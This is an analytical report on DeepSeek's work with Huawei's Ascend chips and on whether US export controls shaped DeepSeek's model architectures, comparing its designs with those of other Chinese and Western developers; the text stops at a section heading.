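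DeepSeek had tested the main kernel for V4's experts on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but at first it published only the Nvidia version. On 30 September 2026 it released libraries for calculation and communication on Ascend, along with work on a supernode of 128 Ascend 950s, as reported in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) notes that DeepSeek measured the communication library on a hand-tuned experimental system. Tests of single components do not show how fast a whole model would train.

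The evidence for inference is better. On 1 December, DeepSeek published operating data and DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, half of the users served by 950DTs received their first token within 277 milliseconds, compared with 205 milliseconds on an unnamed rival chip. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that each 950DT earned 118 yuan an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, about 37 per cent of what the rival chip earned.

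TecnoAndroid and World Journal's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%* identify the rival as a Blackwell chip. World Journal reports that the 950DT generates text at about 42 per cent of Blackwell's speed, and TecnoAndroid reports that it reads prompts at about a third of Blackwell's speed. These figures fit the specifications, since the 950DT has half of Blackwell's memory bandwidth and a fifth of its processing power. The figures come from about two hours of DeepSeek's own traffic, and comparing the cost of using the two chips would also require their prices.

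Recent software and spreading the experts over 64 chips instead of 32 raised each chip's output from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second. With twice as many chips, each chip holds half as many experts and each expert serves twice as many conversations, so a chip reads fewer parameters for every token it produces. This method needs fast links between chips, which the 950DT has. DeepInfer also runs on Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek can use either.

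### Training on Chinese chips

DeepSeek's first known attempt to pretrain a model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, uses thousands of chips for weeks. After the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged the company to train its next model, R2, on Ascend, according to three people who spoke to the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model* lists the problems they reported, which were unstable performance, slow links between chips and the limits of CANN. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. One source said the failure was a main reason R2 missed its planned May 2025 release.

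DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and has confirmed only that the model can run on Huawei's chips. Two people in the semiconductor industry told the New York Times that DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*. A senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in mainland China, apparently in violation of the export controls. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* adds that the official expected DeepSeek to claim it had used Huawei's chips instead. The official is unnamed and not neutral, since the US government enforces the controls, but the industry sources also named Nvidia.

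In June 2026, the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, adjusting all 1.6 trillion of its parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training, the final stage that trains a model to be an assistant, is a serious test of the software at this size, but it usually takes far less computation than pretraining (for V3, about 0.2 per cent as much).

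In January 2026, Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, said it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend servers. A month later it released GLM-5, a much larger language model, and said it could run on Ascend and other Chinese chips. That does not establish which chips Zhipu used to train GLM-5.

The delivery company Meituan also says it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. If accurate, these claims show that large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible, but they come from the companies themselves, and Alibaba's is about unfinished models.

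Reports conflict on when DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Chinese chips. In September 2026, Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference and had no plans to train on them (TechNode, 2026). The same month, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that training on Chinese chips was one of the company's biggest strategic bets. On 3 November, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported, citing industry sources, that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Ascend. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) gave 2027 as the target.

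Later that month, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the training was already under way. But in December, UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* quoted Xu as saying that Huawei was still testing its 950DT supernodes for training and expected to deliver them in quantity around the turn of the year. TecnoAndroid wrote around the same time that DeepSeek still used Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek may have begun with trial runs and may be planning the main run for 2027, which would reconcile most of these accounts. All the reports that V5 is training on Ascend rely on unnamed sources, and none gives the number of chips or any results.

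### DeepSeek's part in Huawei's next chips

On 19 October 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek was helping Huawei design AI chips. According to Exame's summary, Huawei engineers work in DeepSeek's offices and adopt its suggestions on how to divide calculations and move data between processors. DonanımHaber's *DeepSeek, Huawei'nin yeni yapay zekâ çiplerini tasarlamasına yardımcı oluyor* attributes the report to two people close to the matter. Many outlets repeated the story, most without adding independent evidence.

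Collaboration between Huawei and DeepSeek is plausible. Huawei spoke of close cooperation on chips and models when V4 came out, and DeepSeek's V4 report includes a list of requests to chip makers. DeepSeek asks for enough power to run arithmetic, memory and links at full load simultaneously, and for faster signals between chips. It also proposes replacing the function inside each expert with a simpler one that needs no exponentials or divisions, because the current function can delay the matrix circuits.

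DeepSeek's influence on the chips is less certain. UDN's *DeepSeek工程師參與華為晶片設計 訓練環節徹底「去輝達化」* says DeepSeek's suggestions will go into chips due in early 2027, when Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT. New AI chips normally take several years to develop, and Huawei announced the 960's main features in September 2025. Unless the collaboration began long before UDN's report, DeepSeek could probably affect only details of that chip, its software or the way Huawei connects it to other chips. It could have more influence on later generations.

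DeepSeek is also developing its own inference chip, according to three unnamed sources cited in Capacity's *China's DeepSeek reportedly developing in-house AI chip to cut Nvidia, Huawei reliance* (2026). The project was at an early stage in July 2026.

### Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips

The Chinese government also limits which chips Chinese developers use. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* repeats an August 2025 Financial Times report that Beijing had told technology companies to justify their orders of Nvidia's H20. Washington had only just agreed to let Nvidia sell that chip again.

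In January 2026, as the United States moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told import agents the chip was not permitted. Later reports said that some companies had received conditional approval, and Beijing does not appear to have published a formal ban. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee in April that no H200s had gone to China. The Business Times attributes this to Beijing's instructions to buy Chinese chips and to American lawmakers who wanted closer oversight of how Chinese buyers would use the H200.

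This pressure gives developers a reason to make portable models, and their customers a reason to want them, even when Washington would let both buy from Nvidia. According to The Information, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950PRs before V4's release, partly to offer the model through their cloud services, and the chip's price rose by 20 per cent. Those chips would have been little use for a model that ran only on Nvidia hardware.

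Despite official encouragement, Huawei's Ascend chips were not ready to train R2, and Huawei still cannot make enough chips. It planned to produce about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, well short of demand, according to Hindustan Times. One reason is US controls on chip-making machines, and TecnoAndroid adds that many of the Chinese-made memory stacks are faulty. After the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, some companies that turned to the 950DT faced waits of about a year. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, reportedly to free computing power for training.

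## Did the export controls cause these designs?

The export controls probably gave DeepSeek another reason to save computing power, but the evidence that they caused its model architectures is weak. They explain some of its work to cope with slow links between chips much better than they explain compressed attention, but that work was mostly software.

The view that the controls caused these designs became popular after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Angela Zhang (2025), a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote that the restrictions had "the opposite effect" from the one intended. CSIS quotes her as calling China's gains in efficiency "a direct response" to the controls. John Villasenor makes the fullest argument, in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). He writes that a company with plenty of chips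 feels little pressure to use them efficiently, whereas DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not reach the top by adding more advanced chips, so they looked for better ways to train. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the efficiency "likely a knock-on effect" of the controls. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) adds that outside constraints encouraged work in areas that richer companies had neglected.

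In *When Tech Bans Stimulate More Than Stymie China*, Gardels quotes the Chinese scholar Zheng Yongnian, who argued in 2018 that Western bans had pushed China to develop its own crewed spacecraft, supercomputers and weapons. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, says that chip controls have sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency. In all these cases, China learned to make what it could no longer buy, as Huawei is doing with its Ascend chips, whereas DeepSeek's engineers are said to have found ways to need fewer chips.

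The controls caused a design only if, without them, DeepSeek would have been less likely to develop it or would have developed it later. Chips were scarce and the designs save chips, but those facts alone do not show this. Few of the commentators offer evidence on that point.

### How scarcity can direct invention

The theory behind the claim is called induced innovation. The British economist John Hicks proposed it in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), where he argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. High wages, for example, encourage labour-saving machines.

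W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that companies want to reduce their total costs, and a dollar saved on labour is worth no more than a dollar saved on anything else. The same objection applies to AI, because a laboratory with 100,000 chips also gains a great deal from a model that needs half as many.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the modern version of the theory in papers published in 2002 and 2010. In his models, the effect of scarcity depends on how well other inputs can replace the scarce one. A simple formula shows why:

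results = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (*A* × *C*) + 1 ÷ *W*)

In this formula, *C* is the number of chips, *A* is how much useful work a design gets out of each chip, and *W* is everything else, such as researchers and data. Researchers are modelled as a poor substitute for chips. If all three variables equal 1, the result is 0.5, and a 10 per cent increase in either *A* or *W* raises it by 4.8 per cent.

If export controls halve *C*, the result falls to 0.33. A 10 per cent improvement in *A* then raises it by 6.5 per cent, while the same improvement in *W* raises it by only 3.1 per cent, so the laboratory has a reason to shift its research towards efficient designs. But because the result is smaller, the improvement in *A* adds only 0.022, slightly less than the 0.024 (4.8 per cent) it would have added before the controls. The laboratory therefore has less to gain from research overall, although with other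 numbers the absolute gain could rise. If researchers could easily replace chips, scarcity would instead steer research away from efficiency.

Export controls can change the direction of a laboratory's research and also reduce the amount it does. Villasenor emphasises the change in direction. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) emphasises the reduction, because a laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments to test new designs. After R1's release, Acemoglu (2025) wrote that the episode raised difficult questions for the United States. In the version that the Taipei Times (2025) printed, he said it was unclear whether the controls had failed, since DeepSeek might still need the most powerful chips to make further advances.

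### Which designs match the rules

If the rules shaped the designs directly, each design should save the resource that the rules had made scarce. One way to identify that resource is to compare the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3, with the H100. The other is to look at what the rules restricted in new chips when DeepSeek published the design.

| Design | What it saves | Reduced on the H800? | Restricted in new chips at the time? | DeepSeek's main stated reason |
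|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained experts, January 2024 | arithmetic | no | yes | more specialised experts |
| Multi-head latent attention, May 2024 | memory | no | no | efficient inference |
| Four-server limit, December 2024 | traffic between servers | no | no | less InfiniBand traffic |
| Training without tensor parallelism, December 2024 | traffic inside a server | yes | no | slow NVLink |
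| DualPipe, December 2024 | time spent waiting for transfers | partly | no | heavy traffic between chips |
| 8-bit training, December 2024 | arithmetic and memory | no | yes, for arithmetic | faster training |
| Sparse attention, 2025 | arithmetic on long texts | no | yes | cost of long texts |
| Cache shared between layers, September 2026 | memory | no | partly | cost of serving agents |

Training without tensor parallelism is the only choice that fully fits the H800's limitation, which was reduced bandwidth between GPUs in the same server, and it is a software decision. DualPipe is also software, but it fits only partly because it mostly hides the time spent on transfers between servers. None of the architectural changes reduces the need for bandwidth within a server, and fine-grained experts increase it.

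More of the designs match the rules on new chips, because those rules have limited processing power since October 2023 and these designs save arithmetic. However, nearly every developer wants to save arithmetic, as Google's early work on experts shows. DeepSeek also published its fine-grained expert design less than three months after the October 2023 rule, so the research must have been well under way when the rule was issued.

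DeepSeek's stated reasons support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence, because technical papers usually give technical reasons and a Chinese company may prefer not to discuss American policy. DeepSeek's engineers did, however, blame regulation for the small size of their cluster.

That remark suggests a better version of the causal claim, in which the export controls influenced DeepSeek's designs by limiting how many good chips it could get. A company with fewer chips benefits from saving arithmetic, memory or data traffic, regardless of which of these the rules restrict. For this version to be true, DeepSeek must have been short of chips when it developed these designs, but the designs need not match any particular limit in the rules.

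Defenders of the controls have given a reason to doubt that the controls caused these designs. RAND says the H800 matched the H100's performance, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* says the controls took full effect only in October 2023. Both use these claims to argue that DeepSeek's success does not prove the controls failed. But if the claims are right, the controls were also too mild in 2023 to have forced DeepSeek into new designs.

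### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek started with a large stock of chips that its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought before any of the rules. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), a Chinese business publication's interview with DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, reports that High-Flyer had 100 GPUs in 2015 and about 1,000 in 2019. Its first supercomputer, Firefly I, had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. In 2021, the company invested a billion yuan in a second, with about 10,000 A100s. By one count that Yu cites, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs in 2023.

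Liang said he bought the chips mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He said a few cards would have been enough for trading, but researchers always want to follow small experiments with larger ones. He did not mention a fear of future restrictions.

These A100s had about one and a half times the 16-bit processing power of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. DeepSeek did most of V3's training in an 8-bit format that the A100 does not support, and the H800s were faster at 8 bits than the A100s were at 16. Still, the two clusters' speeds are close enough that DeepSeek had enough processing power for a model of V3's size before it bought any H800s. It would have needed some of the A100s for experiments and for serving users.

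Estimates of DeepSeek's later chip holdings conflict. According to CSIS, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis said in early 2025 that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s in addition to the A100s. It estimated that they had spent 1.63 billion dollars on servers. Because an H20 has 15 per cent of an H100's processing power, the newer chips would equal about 24,500 H100s. Training V3 would have used about a twelfth of that capacity.

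Zhang Yushuo reports a much lower figure in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, citing minutes of a 2026 investor meeting. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips in July 2026, and most of them had arrived in the previous two months. If so, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 that spring, well after SemiAnalysis had credited it and its owner, High-Flyer, with far more. High-Flyer may have kept many of the chips, or one of the figures may be wrong. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, and neither DeepSeek nor Liang has confirmed the minutes.

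The uncertainty matters because a company with 24,500 H100 equivalents would have been much less constrained than one with a few thousand. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) does not settle the question either. It calculates that DeepSeek's methods would achieve the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s and finds no technical evidence that the company evaded the controls. But it notes that it is hard to tell from a finished model which chips trained it.

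### What Liang Wenfeng said

In July 2024, two months after DeepSeek released V2, Liang told the same Chinese publication that money had never been a problem for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race* gives the interview in full. The remark is good evidence that the controls were constraining DeepSeek by then, but Liang was answering a question about raising money and did not connect the bans to any design.

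When the interviewer asked why DeepSeek worked on new model structures instead of copying Meta's Llama, as most Chinese companies did, Liang said his goal was artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities. He said this required a stronger model "with limited resources", but did not say whether he meant chips, money or both.

Liang said that multi-head latent attention began with a young researcher who reviewed how attention methods had developed and then thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team, which spent months getting the idea to work. Liang also said that anyone at the company could use chips from its training cluster at any time without approval. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone set out to solve a problem the export controls had created. The controls may still have had an influence, since a company that is short of chips may be more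 willing to support such an idea.

CSIS cites another of Liang's remarks as evidence that the controls were hurting DeepSeek. It reports him saying, in an interview it does not identify, that US restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results because the H800 is worse than the H100 for training large models. Liang gives the same range in the July 2024 interview but explains it differently. He estimates that the best Chinese models need twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because of their structure and training methods. They may need twice as much again because they learn less from the same data, for a total of four times. He does not mention chips in this answer. In a second translation, by MR Online, he also attributes the first twofold gap to structure and training.

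If CSIS meant this interview, it misread Liang. In mid-2024, nearly two years after the first rule, he thought that Chinese models used computing power less efficiently than the best foreign ones. He described DeepSeek's work on architecture as an attempt to catch up with foreign laboratories that had far more chips. His account is hard to reconcile with Villasenor's view that abundant chips had made those laboratories careless.

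By 2026, Liang's view had apparently changed. In the investor minutes, he attributes all of China's disadvantages in AI to a lack of computing power, which he says results from restrictions on buying chips and from having less capital than American companies. DeepSeek also claims in the minutes that it gets results comparable to those of leading American companies with about a twentieth of their computing power.

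### Whether DeepSeek's gains were unusual

CSIS accepts that efficiency, including methods suited to the H800, was the most attractive line of research open to Chinese developers. But it calls the claim that the controls caused these designs deeply flawed. It argues that every leading AI company tries to save computing power, and that DeepSeek's gains continued a trend that began long before the controls.

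According to RAND, better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months for 12 years. Those 18 halvings reduce the requirement by a factor of about 262,000. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate of nearly the same rate, a threefold improvement each year.

How V3 compares with this trend depends on which earlier model we measure it against. RAND describes V3 as a GPT-4-level model. OpenAI released GPT-4 21 months earlier, so if V3 followed the trend, it would need about a sixth of GPT-4's computing power. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or 6.4 times V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴, which puts V3 almost exactly on the trend. But V3 is better than the original GPT-4, so this comparison understates V3's efficiency.

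Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is closer to V3 in date and quality. It appeared five months before V3 and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, more than 11 times as many as V3. The trend predicts only about one and a half times as many. But Llama uses all of its parameters for every token, and Liang said in 2024 that its structure was about two generations behind the best. V3 was therefore far ahead of the most prominent American open-weight model. Companies like OpenAI and Google do not publish enough about their designs for outsiders to know whether V3 was also ahead of their models.

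Even if V3 was exactly on the trend, DeepSeek might not have produced it without the controls, because the trend consists of many separate inventions and some of them could be responses to scarcity. V3's place on the trend would be better evidence against the stronger claim that the controls sped up AI progress generally.

CSIS also argues that China might be further ahead in AI today without the controls, and that most of the chips that would have gone to China went to American customers instead. RAND adds that if scarcity really helped, poor start-ups would be leading the field. These are good arguments against the idea that the controls strengthened China overall, but they don't show whether the controls changed what DeepSeek's engineers worked on. That could have happened even if the controls harmed the company. In the earlier formula, for example, halving the number of chips made efficiency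 research relatively more valuable while cutting the result by a third.

### A trading firm with limited money

DeepSeek's origins in high-speed trading explain some of its engineering independently of the export controls. It grew out of High-Flyer, a trading firm that competes with others to react to new information within nanoseconds. According to CSIS, such firms constantly tune their computers and networks, often with unusual methods of their own, and High-Flyer was doing so before the export controls and before DeepSeek existed. Leading American AI labs told CSIS that they also recruit engineers from high-speed trading.

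This background fits very well with DeepSeek's work on networks, scheduling and low-level code. It could even explain why DeepSeek overcame the H800's slow links when other companies might have accepted the delay. It explains less about multi-head latent attention, which changes the model's mathematics and came from a researcher's interest in attention.

Price competition is a poor explanation for the early designs because it came after them. When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, it charged one yuan per million tokens to run the model, about a seventh of the cost of Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo, according to ChinaTalk. ByteDance then cut the price of its main model to match, and other large Chinese companies followed. Liang said the reaction surprised him, since DeepSeek had only added a small margin to its costs, which its new architecture had reduced. The resulting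 price war may have influenced DeepSeek's later models, and the company gave the cost of serving agents as a reason for V4.1-Flash's smaller cache.

A shortage of money is harder to separate from a shortage of chips, because both leave a laboratory with less computing power. Mistral could buy any chip it could afford, and it also adopted mixture-of-experts. Liang's statements about money changed over time. In 2023, he told Yu that venture capital firms were reluctant to fund research that might take years to earn anything, although High-Flyer had a sufficient budget. In 2024, he said money was not a problem. The 2026 minutes mention lack of capital alongside the chip restrictions.

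According to the minutes, Liang also said that the largest AI models have about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions in the best Chinese models. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all of its new funding on computing power. Yicai reported that the funding was more than $7.4 billion.

The claim is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own figures for V3. Training a model with 800 billion active parameters on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with its H800s, that would take about 51 million GPU hours and cost roughly 100 million dollars at the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3, two dollars per GPU hour. Liang must have been thinking of much more training data, years of experiments, or the cost of buying chips instead of renting them. Chips may also cost far more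 in China than that rental price implies, in which case the controls would be part of the reason DeepSeek's money buys too little computing power.

### Other Chinese developers under the same rules

The rules applied equally to every company based in China, so if the rules largely determined model design, Chinese developers should have arrived at similar designs. Nearly all the large developers did adopt mixture-of-experts for their feed-forward networks, but their attention designs differed.

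MiniMax, a Shanghai company, tried to avoid most of the KV cache altogether. Its MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, uses a form of linear attention in seven of every eight layers. Such a layer does not store a key and a value for each earlier token. It keeps one table *S* of fixed size and updates it with each new token's key *k* and value *v*:

*S* = *S* + *v* × *k*ᵀ

output = *S* × *q*

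The product *v* × *k*ᵀ is a table with one entry for each pairing of a number in *v* with a number in *k*, and *S* is the running sum of these tables. Multiplying *S* by a query *q* gives a sum of all the values so far, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. MiniMax's version also gives older values less weight. *S* takes up the same space after a million tokens as after ten, but the model can't use it to look up a particular token exactly, so MiniMax kept ordinary attention in every eighth layer.

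Moonshot, a Beijing company, adopted DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention for Kimi K2 in July 2025. It used half as many attention heads as DeepSeek's V3 because the extra heads greatly increased the computation needed for long texts and improved the model only slightly. Alibaba used ordinary grouped-query attention in its largest Qwen3 model in April 2025, then linear attention in three-quarters of the layers of Qwen3-Next that September.

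| Model | Release | Attention | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | linear in seven of eight layers | about 41 KB |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | grouped-query | about 193 KB |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | multi-head latent | about 70 KB |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | linear in three of four layers | about 25 KB |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | grouped-query | about 254 KB |

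The cache sizes, calculated from the models' published dimensions at two bytes per number, differ by a factor of ten. They exclude the fixed tables of the linear layers. MiniMax went back to ordinary attention in M2, which stores about six times as much per token as its predecessor. A MiniMax researcher explained that models with linear attention had matched ordinary ones on common tests but fell behind on complicated reasoning as they grew, and that the software for them was less mature.

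MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek all reported training on H800s. The same chip and the same rules were compatible with at least three approaches to attention, and MiniMax changed its approach for reasons of quality and software. This is good evidence that the controls did not dictate multi-head latent attention in particular, though scarcity may still have led several companies to look for savings and find different ones. The comparison is also limited because cache size matters mainly when a model is serving users, which a company may do on different chips from the ones it used for training.

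### Statistical studies

Economists have begun to measure how Chinese companies responded to American restrictions, mostly in the chip industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. This is weak evidence about the design of language models, because the study covered only chip companies, which may have increased their research to replace foreign technology or to obtain government subsidies.

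Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They studied activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing program code, around four American policy decisions: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They measured this activity by counting forks, which are copies of a project that developers make in their own accounts. For five weeks on either side of each decision, they compared the number of forks with the number in the week just before it.

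After the decisions, projects related to language models each gained an average of 0.143 more forks a week from developers the study associates with China, or about one more for every seven projects. The increase from developers it associates with the United States was 0.012. Jin and colleagues also compared the difference between the two countries with the same difference for unrelated projects, to remove changes that affected all kinds of software. They describe the results as consistent with a turn towards open AI systems under tighter restrictions, but do not claim to have shown that the restrictions caused it.

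Caution is justified, partly because Jin and colleagues did not know where the developers were. They assigned every fork made in the hours from 0 to 17 to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, so if they did not convert the times to another time zone, the Chinese group includes the whole working day in Europe and the morning in New York. That group also covers 18 of the 24 hours, so it would have gained more forks per project even if interest in language models had grown by the same percentage everywhere.

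The timing of the decisions may also have affected the results. If the researchers counted weeks back from each decision, the baseline for October 2022 falls in China's National Day holiday, when many developers are away, so activity would have risen afterwards even without the controls. Comparing the results with unrelated projects should remove much of this effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction. DeepSeek released V3 three and a half weeks after the December 2024 rule, so some of the later forks may reflect interest in new Chinese models rather than a response to the rule.

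Jin and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms connected with saving resources, in six groups: smaller models, cheaper fine-tuning, faster inference, cheaper training, lower memory use, and running models on phones and other small devices. For each quarter, they subtracted the American count from the Chinese count and compared the difference with a baseline quarter. The baseline is the third quarter of 2022, just before the first rule, in their description of the methods, but 2020 in a figure caption. They report that China's relative emphasis on several of these topics increased after the rule.

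However, the calculation uses the number of efficiency papers, not their share of all AI papers. Suppose China and the United States each publish 1,000 AI papers in a quarter, 10 per cent of them on efficiency. If China's total then doubles and nothing else changes, it publishes 100 more efficiency papers than the United States, although its researchers are no more interested in the subject than before. China's total output of AI research was growing quickly, according to the study. OpenAI also released ChatGPT two months after the baseline quarter, and interest in making language models cheaper increased around the world.

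The search terms are broad, too. They include "adapter", "lightweight network" and "mobile device", along with "KV cache" and "cache compression", but not mixture-of-experts or latent attention.

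## How the designs spread outside China

Companies that face no chip restrictions have also adopted some of DeepSeek's designs, so the designs must be useful even without those restrictions. Mixture-of-experts layers with a hundred or more experts have spread furthest. Fewer developers outside China have adopted multi-head latent attention (MLA), and several large American companies reduce their KV caches in other ways.

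Almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models, because their developers publish a configuration file that lists the number of layers, experts and attention heads. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025), which was updated until April 2026, uses these files to compare several dozen models. The table shows the main models from outside China, with DeepSeek-V3 for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Release | Experts used per token | Active parameters | Attention |
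|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 8 of 256, 1 shared | 5.5% of 671 billion | multi-head latent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 1 of 128, 1 shared | 4% of 400 billion | grouped-query |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4 of 128 | 4% of 117 billion | grouped-query, half the layers limited to recent tokens |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | December 2025 | 4 of 128, 1 shared | 6% of 673 billion | multi-head latent |
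| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | December 2025 | 6 of 128, 1 shared | 10% of 30 billion | grouped-query in a few layers |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | January 2026 | 4 of 256, 1 shared | 3% of 400 billion | grouped-query, most layers limited to recent tokens |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | March 2026 | 22 of 512, 1 shared | 10% of 120 billion | grouped-query in a few layers |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | March 2026 | 4 of 128, 1 shared | 5% of 119 billion | multi-head latent |
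| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | August 2026 | 8 of 384 | 4% of 314 billion | based on multi-head latent |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 | 4 of 128, 1 shared | 5% of about 1 trillion | not given |

The figures for Mistral Large 4 come from news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, an Austrian news report that summarises the model card but does not describe the model's attention mechanism.

The size of a model's experts is a better guide to DeepSeek's influence than its share of active parameters, since Llama 4 Maverick has a lower share than V3 but a much older kind of expert. A rough measure of expert size is the length of an expert's hidden layer divided by the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. This ratio is 3.5 for Mixtral, 1.6 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.0 for gpt-oss, 0.6 for Mistral Large 3 and 0.3 for V3.

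### Developers that credit DeepSeek

Motif Technologies, a South Korean company, says it based its methods on DeepSeek's. Its technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), describes an attention method that combines MLA's compressed cache with differential attention, in which a head subtracts one set of attention weights from another to cancel out irrelevant tokens. Motif also uses a modified version of DeepSeek's connections between layers. Its model chooses 8 of 384 experts for each token, as Moonshot's Kimi K2 does.

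Nvidia credits DeepSeek for part of the design of Nemotron 3 Nano. Its report on the model cites Dai and colleagues for the small experts. Nvidia balances the load across these experts with DeepSeek's bias method and adds the older penalty from GShard. It did not adopt MLA. Most of the model's layers for combining information across tokens are Mamba-2 layers, which keep a record of fixed size, much like the linear attention that MiniMax tried.

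In Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia also changed the experts. The model shortens each token's list from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before sending it to the experts, and expands the result afterwards. Sending a token to 22 experts then takes about 22,500 numbers, slightly fewer than sending the full list to six. Nvidia had plenty of fast links, but its design would have suited the H800 better than DeepSeek's design, because it uses many experts without a matching increase in traffic.

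### Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, does not mention DeepSeek, and the company has not published a technical report. But like DeepSeek's V3, Large 3 has 61 layers and 128 attention heads and represents each token with 7,168 numbers, according to the cloud company Vultr's page on the model, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. Raschka found that the language model's architecture differs from V3's only in that Mistral halved the number of experts and doubled their size.

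Mistral almost certainly used V3 as its template, though it probably did not reuse V3's parameters. Two companies might independently combine MLA with many experts, but they are very unlikely to both choose 61 layers and 7,168 numbers per token. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,000 H200s, and Raschka notes that Mistral has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which would make V3's parameters awkward to build on.

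Mistral Large 3's experts are twice the size of V3's, so it does as much arithmetic with four experts per token as V3 does with eight. Sending each token to fewer experts reduces traffic between chips. According to the formula in DeepSeek's V4 report, transfers delay experts of V3's size if a chip does more than 4,096 operations for each byte its links move. For experts of Mistral's size, the limit is 8,192. An H200 does about 4,400 operations for each byte moved inside a server, so transfers would slightly delay V3's experts but not Mistral's. DeepSeek had chosen the smaller experts, which need faster links, even though its own links were slower than Mistral's. Mistral has not explained its choice.

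### Mixture-of-experts without DeepSeek's version

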